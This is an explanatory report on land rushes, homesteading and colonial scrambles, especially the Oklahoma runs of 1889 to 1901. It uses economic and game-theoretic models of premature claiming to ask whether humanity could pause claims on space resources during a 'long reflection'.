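# Land Rushes and Colonial Scrambles as Models of Claiming Resources Before They Are Used

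## Why people claim resources before they can use them

A land rush is a race for land that a government has opened to whoever reaches it first. The best-known American one took place in what is now Oklahoma. On 23 March 1889 President Benjamin Harrison issued a proclamation opening 1,887,796 acres to settlement. According to the National Cowboy Museum, anyone eligible could enter from noon on 22 April and occupy a quarter section, a square of 160 acres. By sunset Guthrie and Oklahoma City, which had been desolate station stops, were home to 10,000 or more settlers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Many people had slipped in before the start and illegally taken prime parcels, and they became known as "Sooners".

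Hardly any settlers in a prairie land rush could have made money from farming in the first month, because their claims were open prairie and a farm needs a house, a well and a ploughed field. They hurried because the land would be gone if they waited. Similarly, European governments in the 1880s claimed territory in Africa that none of their officials had seen. Both are examples of anticipatory claiming, which in this report means taking or reserving a resource before it is worth using, in order to have it later or to keep it from others.

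Economists, historians and lawyers have mostly studied these episodes one at a time. People who think about advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most research and industrial work, have a newer reason to compare them. Nobody owns the metals in the asteroids or most of the Sun's energy, and if such AI sped up technology enough, both might come within reach in a short time.

### Claiming, using and using up

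The word "rush" covers three different acts. Claiming a resource means getting others to treat it as the claimant's, by law or by force. Using it means drawing something of value from it, and using it up means leaving less of it for whoever comes later.

People often claim, use or use up a resource without doing the other two. *The Legal Sooners of 1889 in Oklahoma* (Chapman, 1957) describes how, before the run, ranchers could graze cattle on the district almost without restriction, though they held no title to the ground. The settlers of 22 April claimed land they had not yet used. Neither group used the land up, although bad farming can exhaust soil over some decades. At sea, a crew that lands a cod claims it, uses it and removes it from the stock at the same moment, and cannot claim a cod that is still swimming.

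Resources in space would vary in the same way. A company that mines an asteroid uses up the metal. Collecting sunlight today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply, and any sunlight that isn't collected is lost. But two solar collectors cannot occupy the same place, so a claim to the place can still matter a great deal.

These differences determine what a pause would have to stop. Suppose one company held secure title to every asteroid and left them all untouched for a thousand years. All the metal would still be there, but the question of what it is for would already be partly settled, because only the company could act on whatever people concluded. A ban on use does not by itself keep that question open if claiming continues.

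First possession is the rule that whoever takes an unowned thing first becomes its owner. Under this rule, a hunter who shoots a wild deer on open land owns the deer. Open access is the condition in which anyone may take from a resource and nobody can exclude others, as with a stretch of ocean where any boat may fish. The two often occur together, since a fisher under open access owns only the fish already in the net.

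Economists define rent as what a resource yields beyond the cost of using it. If a plot grows $500 worth of grain a year and farming it costs $400, including the farmer's own labour, the rent is $100 a year. People race to claim resources for their rent, but the race can cost them as much as the rent is worth. Suppose a plot's rents are worth $1,000 in total, and ten people each spend $100 on a faster horse and weeks of waiting at the border. One of them gets the plot, but as a group they gain nothing because they spent $1,000 competing for it. Economists call this loss rent dissipation.

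Preemption means acting early because one expects a rival to act if one waits. A shop chain preempts a competitor, for example, when it hears that the competitor is looking at a corner site and leases the site without any plans for it. Governments can also preempt rivals by having private people occupy land. Allen and Leonard (2024) note in *Late Homesteading* that scholars have linked the American policy of giving farms to settlers with the wish to establish federal sovereignty over western lands, where the Confederacy, foreign powers and the Indian Wars threatened it. On that account, settlers who came for farms also served the government by occupying the land.

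A holding condition is what a claimant must do to keep a claim. Under the Homestead Act of 1862 a settler had to live on the land and farm it, normally for five years, before receiving full title.

Calling this land "unowned" can mislead. The Oklahoma district lay within land that the Creek and Seminole nations had ceded to the United States in 1866, and the later Oklahoma openings also drew on land of Native nations. In most colonial cases, people already lived on the land and had their own rules about it. The rule of first possession could apply among the newcomers only after some government had decided that the earlier owners' rights had ended or did not count. The $1,000 example above leaves out those owners' losses, which were often the largest cost of a land rush.

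### The proposal to wait

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would resolve hard moral questions before taking irreversible steps such as settling space. The philosopher William MacAskill explained the idea in the interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), and another philosopher, Toby Ord, discussed it in *The Precipice* (2020).

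Aristotle was extremely able and cared about ethics, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill argues that people today are probably making similarly serious moral mistakes without noticing, and that a civilisation that spread to other stars now would take those mistakes with it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the passages in which he describes a remedy. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then, with far more intelligence and knowledge than it has now, it would hold off from settling the stars or building any one kind of civilisation while perhaps ten billion people spent 10,000 years working out what is of value. MacAskill compares this to thinking about one's values before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as about seven hours in an eighty-year life.

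Proponents of the long reflection have never agreed on how long it should last. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill suggested in another 2018 interview. According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has since explained that the long reflection was not meant as an exact plan. The essay favours a much shorter version and argues that once AI can do the thinking, a few years might bring more progress on these questions than people could make in a thousand.

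A shorter pause is easier to keep in one way, but the same AI would also be speeding up everything else. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could well compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a three-year pause would span as much technical change as thirty years do now, which is a long time to leave something valuable unclaimed.

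Some critics doubt that a pause is desirable. The economist Hanson (2021) thinks it is a bad idea, and the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces his main argument. He argues that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take coordination strong enough to be called "world government", and the pause might never end if a small group could veto ending it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that people think worse when they face no commercial or competitive penalty for their errors, and concludes that reflection should continue alongside growth and settlement.

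Hanson's objection is strongest against a pause on everything. A pause only on claims beyond Earth would restrict much less, and governments have agreed to freezes, under which nobody makes, extends or exploits claims for a time. The other criticism does not solve the problem of claims. If people reflect while they expand, whoever expands fastest will hold the most by the time anyone reaches a conclusion.

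Those who wait to claim resources may find them already taken. When MacAskill suggested a million-year pause in an interview, Lucas Perry, the interviewer, immediately asked whether any of this was likely "given race dynamics and that human beings are kind of crazy". MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that growth that makes new resources valuable could reward whoever is most willing to grab them first. The least scrupulous would then gain ground, and the more scrupulous might lower their own standards to keep up. Their historical example is Russia, which had better military technology than many of its neighbours and expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. Russia still owes much of its power to that land.

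A race could also start before a pause is agreed and make one impossible to arrange. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if separate groups rush to settle beyond Earth, it becomes far harder for all of humanity to agree on anything, including a period of reflection.

MacAskill has mentioned one way to avoid a race for resources, which is to divide them up before people reflect on what is valuable. Each of ten billion people would receive one ten-billionth of the universe and could trade it. People who already hold a secure share have less reason to race. MacAskill was unsure whether anyone could enforce such a division, and worried that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many owners might miss it. The suggestion clearly separates claiming from using, but it works only if people believe the shares will hold. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more weight on international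 agreements, provided that governments make them early enough.

### Five hypotheses

The doubt rests on a guess about what people do when something valuable comes within reach and has no accepted owner. People have faced roughly this situation many times. The guess consists of five hypotheses, each of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. Claims come before use pays. The test is the gap between the date of a claim and the date at which working the resource would have covered its costs. A gap alone does not prove foresight, since a settler who went bankrupt may simply have been wrong about the rainfall.

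2. A rival's move, or the fear of one, sets others moving. The competing explanation is a common cause. If steamships get cheaper, several governments may head for the same coast in the same year without giving each other a thought, and the dates would look just like a chain reaction.

3. Advance notice raises spending on speed. In Oklahoma thirty days passed between the proclamation and the starting signal, time enough to buy a horse or to hide in the grass. Notice might also do good, by giving people time to agree on rules. A pause with a known end date is itself a form of advance notice, so this hypothesis bears directly on how one would design a long reflection.

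4. The holding condition decides what form the waste takes. Where the law asks for residence, people build cabins on land not yet worth farming. Where it asks for government, as colonial law did under the name of effective occupation, one would expect flags, forts and treaties of doubtful meaning. A rule that reserves an orbit for whoever launches a satellite should produce satellites that nobody otherwise needs.

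5. Early claims last. Russia fits, but Russia is a single case, and people remember the empires that kept their land better than the claims that lapsed. If latecomers regularly bought, seized or renegotiated what the first arrivals took, then pausing would cost much less than the doubt supposes. This is the hypothesis on which the most depends.

No single kind of evidence can settle all five. Economic theory can show that early claiming follows from a few assumptions, chiefly that the first taker keeps everything, but only records can show how often those assumptions are true. Land offices recorded who claimed which parcel and when, so economists can check whether people moved faster for better land. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) uses more than 73,000 such claims. The files contain less about people who raced and got no land, though what they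 spent on racing is part of the waste.

Land records also contain little evidence of motive. Diplomatic archives contain more, because ministers wrote down why they wanted a territory and whom they feared. But ministers also wrote to persuade colleagues and parliaments, and those who already wanted a colony could use a rival's plans as a convenient argument. Fishery catch data run for decades and measure effort and yield well, so they are good evidence of waste under open access, but they are weaker evidence about early claims because fish in the sea cannot be claimed.

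All of these sources share a bias because they come from places where a rush happened. The main check on this bias is to compare them with other cases, such as territories over which states agreed to freeze their claims. Even then, it can be unclear whether the treaty held people back or there was not yet anything worth taking.

Forecasts are the only evidence that deals directly with a future race in space, and they are the hardest to check. A forecaster assumes a launch cost, a date and a growth rate for industry in orbit, then calculates how large a one-year lead would become. The calculation can show whether a lead would matter if the assumptions held, but not that anyone would race.

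## Economic theory: why competitors claim too early

Economists have a model in which people claim a resource before it is worth using, even though all of them can foresee the loss. Barzel (1968) built it in *Optimal timing of innovations* to study when firms bring out inventions. Haddock applied it to farmland in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, and Anderson and Hill (1990) criticised homesteading in *The Race for Property Rights* for causing wasteful races of this kind. Lueck (1995) then modelled how the law can avoid the waste in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*. Lueck and Miceli (2004) set out the algebra in full in *Property Rights and Property Law*.

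### When a sole owner would settle

Suppose an empty plot of land would yield a rent of 1 in year 0, in thousands of dollars. The rent grows continuously at a rate g, here 3% a year, because the nearby population is growing. To settle the plot, the settler must clear it, build a house and dig a well, at a one-time cost of C, here 100. The interest rate is r, here 5%.

An owner with no rivals can settle at any date. Waiting another year means losing that year's rent but earning interest of rC, or 5, on the 100 not yet spent. The owner therefore waits until the rent reaches 5. A rent that starts at 1 and grows at 3% a year takes ln(5)/0.03 years, or 53.6 years, to reach that level.

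On that date the land is worth the sum of all its future rents, with later rents counting for less because money earns interest. The rent is then 5, growing at 3% a year and discounted at 5%, so the sum is 5 / (0.05 − 0.03) = 250. Subtracting the settling cost of 100 leaves a gain of 150. Discounted back 53.6 years to year 0, that gain is worth about 10.3, and no other settling date gives more.

### When a race would settle it

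Now suppose that the first person to settle the plot owns it forever, and that many people could settle it at the same cost. Anyone who plans to arrive in year 53.6 will find the plot taken, because a rival who arrives a year earlier gives up very little and gets land worth far more than 100. Someone else can beat that rival by arriving another year earlier.

Haddock illustrates the steps with farmers in the east who are considering an empty plot in the west. Their labour and equipment earn 200 a year where they are. In the west they would earn 200 in the best year to move, 10 more with each later year and 10 less with each earlier one. Moving one year too soon costs 10, and any of them would accept that loss to secure all the later gains. A farmer who expects the others to reason this way moves two years too soon, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, the advance stops ten years before the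 best date, because the losses from moving that early, with interest, come to 1,100, which equals the value of all the later gains.

On the plot whose rent grows at 3%, competitors keep claiming earlier until the land is worth exactly what it costs to settle. The land is worth the current rent divided by (r − g), so this happens when the rent is (r − g)C, or 2, which it reaches in year ln(2)/0.03, or 23.1. The winner pays 100 for land worth 100 and expects no profit, so the 10.3 is lost to everyone.

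The winner's 100 earns 2 a year at first, and the return rises only slowly to 5, when a bank would have paid 5 a year from the start. Over thirty years, these shortfalls add up to the whole surplus. A visitor in year 80 would find a prosperous farm with a rent of 11 a year and no sign of the loss, which is one reason historians can easily overlook this kind of waste.

In general, if R is the rent in year 0, the sole owner settles in year ln(rC/R)/g and a racer in year ln((r − g)C/R)/g. The gap between the two is ln(r/(r − g))/g. It doesn't depend on the settling cost or on how valuable the land is at the start. It does depend heavily on growth, as these dates for the same plot show:

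| Interest rate | Growth of rent | Best date (year) | Race date (year) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 160.9 | 138.6 | 22.3 |
| 5% | 2% | 80.5 | 54.9 | 25.5 |
| 5% | 3% | 53.6 | 23.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 4% | 40.2 | 0 | 40.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 13.0 | 10.0 | 3.1 |

The gap widens as growth approaches the interest rate, because more of the land's value lies in the distant future and claimants will accept a longer wait for it. At 4% growth, somebody would take the plot immediately, forty years before it was worth farming. If growth permanently matched the interest rate, the land's calculated value would be infinite and a claim would be worth any price.

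In the last row, both rates are ten times higher than in the main example, as they might be if advanced AI sped up the economy. The gap shrinks from about thirty years to three, but the race still destroys the entire surplus. Governments that noticed competitors claiming resources before using them would have a tenth as long to respond. In every row, a pause that began when the resource became worth using would begin after somebody had claimed it.

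### What a claimant has to do

The waste in this model arises because people must settle the land to own it. Suppose the law let people claim the plot with a signature and settle it whenever they liked. Someone would sign in year 0, leave the land empty for 53.6 years and collect the full 10.3. People might still waste a lot in the rush to sign first, but nobody would farm too early. The land would also have an owner half a century before anyone used it, so making land easy to claim can improve efficiency and still be bad for a pause.

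Sometimes holding the resource itself costs too much. In Lueck and Miceli's example, a rule could have awarded a living bison herd to whoever claimed it first, but guarding a herd on open plains cost too much, so hunters owned only the animals they killed. When people can own only what they take from a stock, they compete by taking too much, as in open-access fishing, rather than by claiming the whole stock too early.

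### Why differences between claimants save part of the rent

The race destroys the whole surplus only if the claimants are all alike. Suppose one person can settle the plot for 80 and everyone else needs 100. The others will not come before year 23.1, when the land becomes worth 100, so the lower-cost settler can arrive just ahead of them and make a profit of 20, worth 6.3 in year 0. With no rivals, the same person would have waited until year 46.2 and made a profit worth 11.9 in year 0. A cost advantage of a fifth therefore saves about half of the surplus. If everyone else needed 250 or more, a settler with costs of 100 could wait until the best date and keep the whole surplus.

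Differences in knowledge have a similar but less reliable effect. Haddock considers a person who knows that a plot is worth more than others think. This person has to claim the plot before the others would, but can't be sure what they believe and so, to be safe, may claim it much earlier than necessary.

If claimants know each other's strengths, there may be no race, because the weaker ones can see that they would lose and so never start. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that under some conditions even a tiny head start is enough to keep rivals out. But if a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader, the firms keep competing.

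Claimants can also spend money to match each other's advantages. If anyone can buy a horse as fast as the best one, the fastest rider loses his advantage and the waste returns as money spent on horses. Lueck and Miceli think this equalising is rarely complete, because people cannot buy talent or luck. They also argue that courts and legislatures tend to recognise claims early and at little expense, while one claimant is still clearly ahead. Libecap adds in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier* (2006) that a holding condition can help by discouraging people who could not put the resource to use.

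Economists disagree about how much waste these races cause in practice. Lueck and Miceli list studies that find wasteful races in homesteading and water rights, and others that argue the waste was minimal in homesteading, mining, patents and radio. In theory, the waste can be at most the whole rent, and it should be less when claimants differ. But we can't determine from the theory how much the people at a particular border differed.

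### Queues, lotteries and auctions

Races and queues are two of several ways to give something away for less than it is worth. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, treated time spent waiting as a substitute for money. Suppose a stadium gives away 100 tickets, each worth $50 to a great many fans whose time is worth $10 an hour. A four-hour wait would take only $40 worth of time, so fans come earlier until the wait reaches five hours. The 100 who get tickets have then used up $5,000 worth of time. In an auction they would have paid $50 each, but the stadium would have the $5,000 to spend.

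So the buyers are no better off in the queue, and the seller is worse off. The exception is again people who differ from the rest, such as a fan whose time is worth $4 an hour and who gives up $20 worth of time in the queue for a $50 ticket.

The loss can also appear suddenly. In *The Parking Lot Problem*, Arbatskaya, Mukhopadhaya and Rasmusen (2001) point out that the value of a car park drops sharply when it has even slightly too few spaces. If there are 100 spaces and 100 drivers, nobody has to come early, but if one more driver wants a space, everyone does. They conclude that when demand is uncertain, supply should be well above average demand. By the same reasoning, even a very large resource can cause a race if people believe it will fall slightly short of demand.

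American mobile phone licences show the difference between giving something away and selling it. From 1984 to 1989 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, awarded 1,408 local licences by lottery. According to Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, applicants had to show that they could build and run a phone network. Firms known as "application mills" sprang up to produce the paperwork, and the commission received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett puts the waste at $500 million to $1 billion and says the Treasury lost several times that sum. The lotteries therefore wasted only part of the licences' value, and the winners kept much of the rest. After the commission switched to auctions for most new licences in 1994, winning bids exceeded $20 billion in less than two years, though some bidders later defaulted.

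An auction of land works the same way. Bidders push the price up to the expected surplus, and the winner then has no reason to settle before the best date. Haddock prefers this remedy to a rising tax on new land. The tax would also remove the reward for coming early, but officials would need to know how fast every plot was gaining value.

However, an auction needs a seller whose title the bidders accept. Haddock concedes in a footnote that if a ruler can get rich by taking title to unowned resources, other rulers will compete to take it first. The race is then between states instead of settlers, and there is no higher authority to hold an auction among them. This is a serious problem for allocating resources beyond Earth.

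In *Why the Rush?*, Allen and Leonard (2026) use the link between homesteading and sovereignty to defend the rush against the charge of waste, arguing that it secured the American West without military force. If so, settlers who came too early took losses but provided security that the government would otherwise have needed soldiers to provide. This is a good defence from the government's point of view. But when several governments are trying to secure the same territory, one side's gain in security is another's loss, and the settlers' losses add to the harm the contest causes.

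### Shorter and weaker titles

Haddock's other remedy is to let titles expire, as patents do. A claimant who will own the land only temporarily has less to gain from arriving early. In the example, a title that lasts 60 years from settlement delays settlement from year 23 to year 35. A title of about 25.5 years delays it to year 53.6, the best date, and a shorter title would delay it too long. Competition still leaves the settler with no profit, but everything the land yields after the title ends goes to the public. Setting the right length requires knowing r and g, and Haddock accepts that a single patent term cannot be ideal for all inventions.

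Doubt about whether a title will last has a similar effect. Suppose every settler expects a 2% chance each year of losing the plot without compensation. The land is then worth the rent divided by 0.04 instead of 0.02, and the race date moves from year 23.1 to year 46.2. This suggests that a freeze could work even if it cannot physically stop anyone. If governments convince people that they will not honour claims made during the freeze, fewer people will find such claims worth making. But insecurity also discourages useful investment and may lead claimants to spend more on defending what they hold.

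### Two rivals who can watch each other

In the contests described so far, whoever comes second gets nothing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied a milder contest in which two firms each decide when to buy a new technology. Its price keeps falling, which gives them a reason to wait, but whoever buys first earns more until the other buys too. Each firm sees at once when the other has bought.

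Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, describes two possible outcomes. The first occurs when a leader would enjoy a long period of extra profit. Going first would be most profitable at a certain date, but a firm that planned to wait until then would expect the other to buy slightly earlier. The firms therefore keep choosing earlier dates, when the price is higher, until the gains from waiting for a lower price are gone and going first is worth no more than following. One firm buys at that early date, the other follows much later, and both earn the same.

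If the second firm would catch up quickly, the first would pay a high price for only a short lead. It is then also an equilibrium for both firms to wait and buy together at a late date, meaning that neither can do better by changing its plan alone. Whether waiting is an equilibrium depends on how long a lead would last, and so partly on how fast the rival can respond.

Hendricks found that even where a lead would be long, a little doubt about the rival can save much of the surplus. In this version, each firm thinks its rival may be an imitator, which would never go first. If a firm holds back at the early date, its rival begins to suspect that it is an imitator and feels less pressure to move. A firm that wants to lead therefore also benefits from holding back, and both wait for some time before either risks moving.

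In experiments, people hold off longer than the pure theory predicts. Hendricks reports experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey on the "centipede game", in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. If both players are fully rational and know it, the game should end at the first move, but only 37 of 662 games did. The results fitted well with a model in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is an altruist. This gives some hope that rivals might hold off, but the experiments had only two players and small stakes. With twenty rivals, it seems much less likely that none of them will go first.

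Coming second can even be an advantage. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini describe a market in which one firm enters early with a poor product, while the other keeps improving its own, enters later and earns more, and no surplus is lost. But if the first firm owned the whole market permanently, as a settler owns a plot, the second could not enter and its better product would be no use.

### Two games with different answers

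Much of this comes down to what each side would like to happen if it could trust the other. Imagine two governments that can either claim a territory now or wait. The numbers below are what one of them gains, and the other faces the same choice. In this game, claiming alone is the best result:

| | Rival waits | Rival claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Claim** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival waits, a government gets 4 by claiming and 3 by waiting. If its rival claims, it gets 1 by claiming and 0 by waiting. Each government therefore does better by claiming, whatever its rival does, so both claim and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better communication doesn't solve it, because a government would still claim even if it were certain its rival would wait.

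Now swap the 4 and the 3:

| | Rival waits | Rival claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 4 | 0 |
| **Claim** | 3 | 1 |

Each government now prefers to wait if the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare. If a government thinks its rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and claiming is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Waiting is at least as good as claiming when p is at least one half, so shared waiting is stable as long as both governments have at least that much confidence in each other. If their confidence drops below that, both will claim, although each would be better off if both waited.

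Which of these games people are in probably depends most on how likely an early claim is to last. Suppose two claimants agreed to wait until year 53.6 and then split the plot's surplus of 150, taking 75 each. If an early claim were sure to hold, a claimant who broke the agreement just before that date would get nearly all of the 150, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. But others might overturn the claim after the settler had spent the 100. With a 70% chance of keeping land worth 250, cheating gives an average of 75 after that expense, the same as sharing. At any lower chance, keeping the agreement pays better.

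Penalties can have the same effect. In the first table, a penalty of 1.5 for claiming would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Rivals are also more likely to wait if waiting makes the resource much more valuable to everyone, if there is enough for latecomers, or if each side can see a claim coming and respond before it is complete.

The number of claimants also matters. Suppose ten claimants face the payoffs in the second table, and one early claim is enough to spoil the result for those who wait. Waiting is then worthwhile for each only if there is at least a 50% chance that all nine others will wait too. If they decide independently, each of the nine must be about 93% likely to wait. A pause that two governments could easily keep might therefore fail among ten that trusted each other just as much.

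A rush looks the same from the outside whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, but the motives differ. In a stag hunt, ministers would write that they would rather nobody took the territory, but cannot let a rival have it. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would want it even if no rival were near. Inspection and reassurance might be enough to stop a rush that comes from fear, but stopping one that comes from wanting the territory also requires penalties.

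### Claim clubs and informal rules

These models leave out the rules that people on frontiers often made for themselves. When prospectors found gold in California in 1848, no federal law governed claims to it. California's population rose from about 50,000 that year to 220,000 in 1852. Yet Libecap describes miners drafting rules wherever twenty or thirty of them gathered in a new district, and more than 600 such camps eventually formed around the West.

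Mining camp rules still gave a claim to whoever took possession first, but limited how much a miner could claim. A miner could normally hold one claim, or two if he had discovered the district. Claims were small, especially along the richest streams, where a surface claim might be 50 to 100 feet wide. Miners had to do little to keep them. One camp in 1852 required work on one day in three during the season, and another in 1853 required a ditch a foot wide and a foot deep within three days. Juries of miners settled disputes. Congress later accepted these practices in the mining laws of 1866 and 1872.

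Cattle ranchers did something similar on the Great Plains in the 1870s. A cow needed at least 25 acres of dry grassland and a ranch commonly needed 10,000, but the Homestead Act allowed a settler only 160. Ranchers therefore divided the range informally through livestock associations. The associations limited the number of animals in common herds, kept outsiders off the range and saved winter pasture. Ranchers could sell their membership along with their land, and buyers valued the membership highly, which suggests that the rules preserved rent.

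*De Facto and De Jure Property Rights* (Alston, Harris and Mueller, 2009) compares frontiers in Australia, Brazil and the United States to see when such arrangements form. They are most likely to form in small groups of similar people who live near each other, share norms and need each other for other things, such as defence. Brazilian coffee planters had less need to cooperate, and hired force was more common on that frontier. Libecap found the same pattern in mining, where the miners at one Californian camp with many Mexicans and many Americans failed to cooperate.

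This is a good reply to the claim that a race must waste everything, but a weaker one to the worry about early claiming. The miners' rules reduced fighting over particular spots after people had arrived, but did nothing to slow the rush to California. The clubs also protected their members by keeping others out, and none existed to leave a resource unclaimed while people decided what to do with it.

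Starting in the late 1880s, homesteaders settled in the middle of the cattle range, and federal officials tore down the ranchers' fences. The ranchers' associations lost control of who entered, and their own members began to break the rules. Ranchers then overgrazed the land purely to hold it, because stripping it was the only way they had left to make it unattractive to newcomers. According to a passage that Libecap quotes, a stockman's only protection was to "keep his range eaten to the ground". The herds became weaker and more vulnerable to drought.

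Early arrivals still often did well out of such conflicts. Alston and colleagues describe a "home court" advantage for whoever is on the land first, since defending is easier than taking and incumbents have had time to gain money and local influence. In all three countries, legal rights to land came to differ from the rights people could enforce. A distant government might give newcomers a legal right to the land, while local officials friendly to the earlier settlers declined to enforce it. In the American case, this lasted more than fifty years.

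People who do well without formal rules also have a reason to oppose them. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* argues that the most skilled users of an unowned resource find the best spots, invest in equipment and keep information to themselves. They then resist reforms that would reduce total waste, and those who would benefit cannot afford to pay them to agree. Libecap adds that people usually keep disagreeing about how serious the losses are until the losses have become very large. Agreement is easiest to reach before anyone has an established position, but that is also when it is hardest to convince people that they need it.

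## Claim records: the Oklahoma land runs and homesteading

Oklahoma offers unusually good evidence about races for land. Between 1889 and 1895 the federal government opened a series of districts with land runs, then switched to a lottery in 1901. The districts were close together, the rules hardly changed, and federal records show who eventually got title to each plot.

### How the government acquired the land

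The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, let the federal government break up reservations. Officials gave each tribal member a private plot and declared the rest "surplus", which non-Native settlers could take. Allen and Leonard report in *Late Homesteading* that the allotment acts removed between 90 and 100 million acres from reservations across the country, about two-thirds of all tribal land.

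In western Oklahoma, the Jerome Commission, a federal body, negotiated the purchases. According to the Oklahoma Historical Society's *The Opening of Oklahoma*, the commissioners told the tribes that allotment would happen whether or not they agreed. Those who refused to sign would get smaller plots and no extra money for the surplus. The commission could pay up to $1.25 an acre but paid between 27 cents and $1. Other figures for the purchases range from 30 cents to $1.46 an acre. Private buyers of public land paid the government at least $1.25 an acre.

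The Cherokee Nation held out longer because it earned hundreds of thousands of dollars by leasing an area called the Cherokee Outlet to cattle ranchers. President Harrison then outlawed grazing there and sent the army to remove the ranchers. With the income gone, the Cherokees agreed to terms.

The Kiowa refused to deal. The commissioners left with a partly signed agreement and, in Washington, replaced it with an altered copy with forged signatures. Even that copy was between 21 and 91 signatures short. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, went to court to stop the allotment, but in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break treaties with tribes. The government had already given the land away in the lottery of 1901.

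The tribes later received additional payments for most of this land because the original prices had been far too low. So a good part of the rent that settlers raced for, and of whatever they wasted in the race, was value the government had taken from the tribes by underpaying them.

### The Boomers

The first run was for the former Creek and Seminole land known as the Unassigned Lands. According to Chapman, surveyors had already divided it into quarter sections by 1874, and a railway from Kansas to Texas crossed it by 1887.

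People known as Boomers spent ten years demanding that the government open the district to settlers. In 1879 a widely reprinted newspaper article about the district caused great excitement, and federal troops stopped a first group of settlers from entering. According to the encyclopedia entry *Boomer Movement*, David L. Payne took over in 1880 and charged a small fee to join his "Oklahoma colony". He and his followers tried to settle the district eight times in four years, and soldiers ejected them every time. After Payne died in 1884, his lieutenant William Couch led another expedition, which the army also removed.

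Some of the movement's supporters did not intend to farm. *James B. Weaver, Kansas, and the Oklahoma Lands, 1884–1890* (Colbert, 2008) mentions backers who expected to profit from outfitting the land seekers and trading with them. A merchant in a border town could gain from a rush even if the average settler gained nothing.

Meanwhile, other white settlers were arriving in the wider Indian Territory as tenants, ranchers, mechanics, railway workers and spouses. Maguire and Wiederholt (2018), in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run*, cite estimates of 6,000 in 1880 and 36,500 in 1886. Most came under private arrangements, although the government later declared many of the leases illegal.

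The Boomers are the clearest case in Oklahoma of people trying to claim land before they were allowed to, and as claimants they failed. The army could find them on open prairie, and the government refused to recognise anything they built. The Springer Amendment, which authorised the opening in 1889, also denied squatters any rights, according to the National Cowboy Museum. But by then the Boomers had moved their campaign to Washington, where they succeeded in getting the land opened. The ban ended because Congress no longer wanted it, although soldiers were still able to keep people out in 1889.

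### The runs, the Sooners and the lottery

After the run of April 1889, the government opened the lands of the Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi and Shawnee in September 1891 and those of the Cheyenne and Arapaho in April 1892. The largest run, for the Cherokee Outlet, followed in September 1893. The U.S. Census Bureau says that the Outlet covered 6.3 million acres and that as many as 100,000 people took part. The last and smallest run was for the Kickapoo reservation in 1895.

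For the start to be fair, everyone had to be outside the border at noon. In his proclamation for the 1889 run, President Harrison warned that "no person entering upon and occupying said lands" before then would ever acquire rights there. The Sooners ignored the warning and hid inside the border.

Courts enforced the rule strictly, even against people who had good reasons to be inside. In *Smith v. Townsend* (1893), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a railway employee who already lived on the tract he wanted. The Court also rejected the claim of a deputy marshal whose superior had ordered him into the district. He had gone to a plot immediately after noon and begun to dig a well. He had broken no orders, but he had started several miles ahead of everyone on the border. The Court was still hearing such disputes in 1903, when *Potter v. Hall* raised the question of whether a man had lost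 his rights by entering the district before the run, although he was outside again at noon on the day. This litigation was also a cost of racing, which estimates based on horses and waiting time would miss.

In 1901 the government used a lottery instead of a run to distribute the Kiowa, Comanche, Apache and Wichita lands. People registered at El Reno or Fort Sill in July and waited for a draw. HistoryNet quotes Ethan Allen Hitchcock, the Secretary of the Interior, who wanted to improve on "the old method of wild scramble" and complained of outrages, contested claims and "utter disregard of law and order". In 1906 the government sold another area by auction. Some families tried more than one method. Mattie Carroll, one of the Black settlers whom the Oklahoma Historical Society describes, found a homestead with her mother and sister in the Cheyenne and Arapaho run, and later bid successfully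 with her husband for former Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land.

### How quickly people claimed the good land

In *Rationing by racing*, Allen and Leonard adapt Barzel's theory of queues to races. If people race for rent, they should spend more on speed where the land is better and arrive sooner where it is easier to reach. Allen and Leonard test these predictions with homestead claims from the five runs and the lottery.

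The data on claims come from land patents, the documents by which the federal government transferred title. A patent identifies the plot to within a section, a square mile with room for four homesteads. It gives the date of the title, not of the claim. Because of the residence rule, Allen and Leonard subtract five years from that date to estimate when each homesteader arrived. The estimate is usually close but not exact. Nannita Daisey, a well-known participant in the 1889 run, received her title in June 1895, so the method would place her arrival in June 1890, more than a year too late.

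The study then uses two tools from medical statistics. The first is the survival curve, which in medicine shows the share of patients still alive at each date after treatment. Here it shows the share of land still unclaimed at each date after an opening, so a steep fall means that people claimed the land quickly. The second is a hazard model, which estimates how the chance that unclaimed land will be claimed in the next short period depends on the land's quality and other factors.

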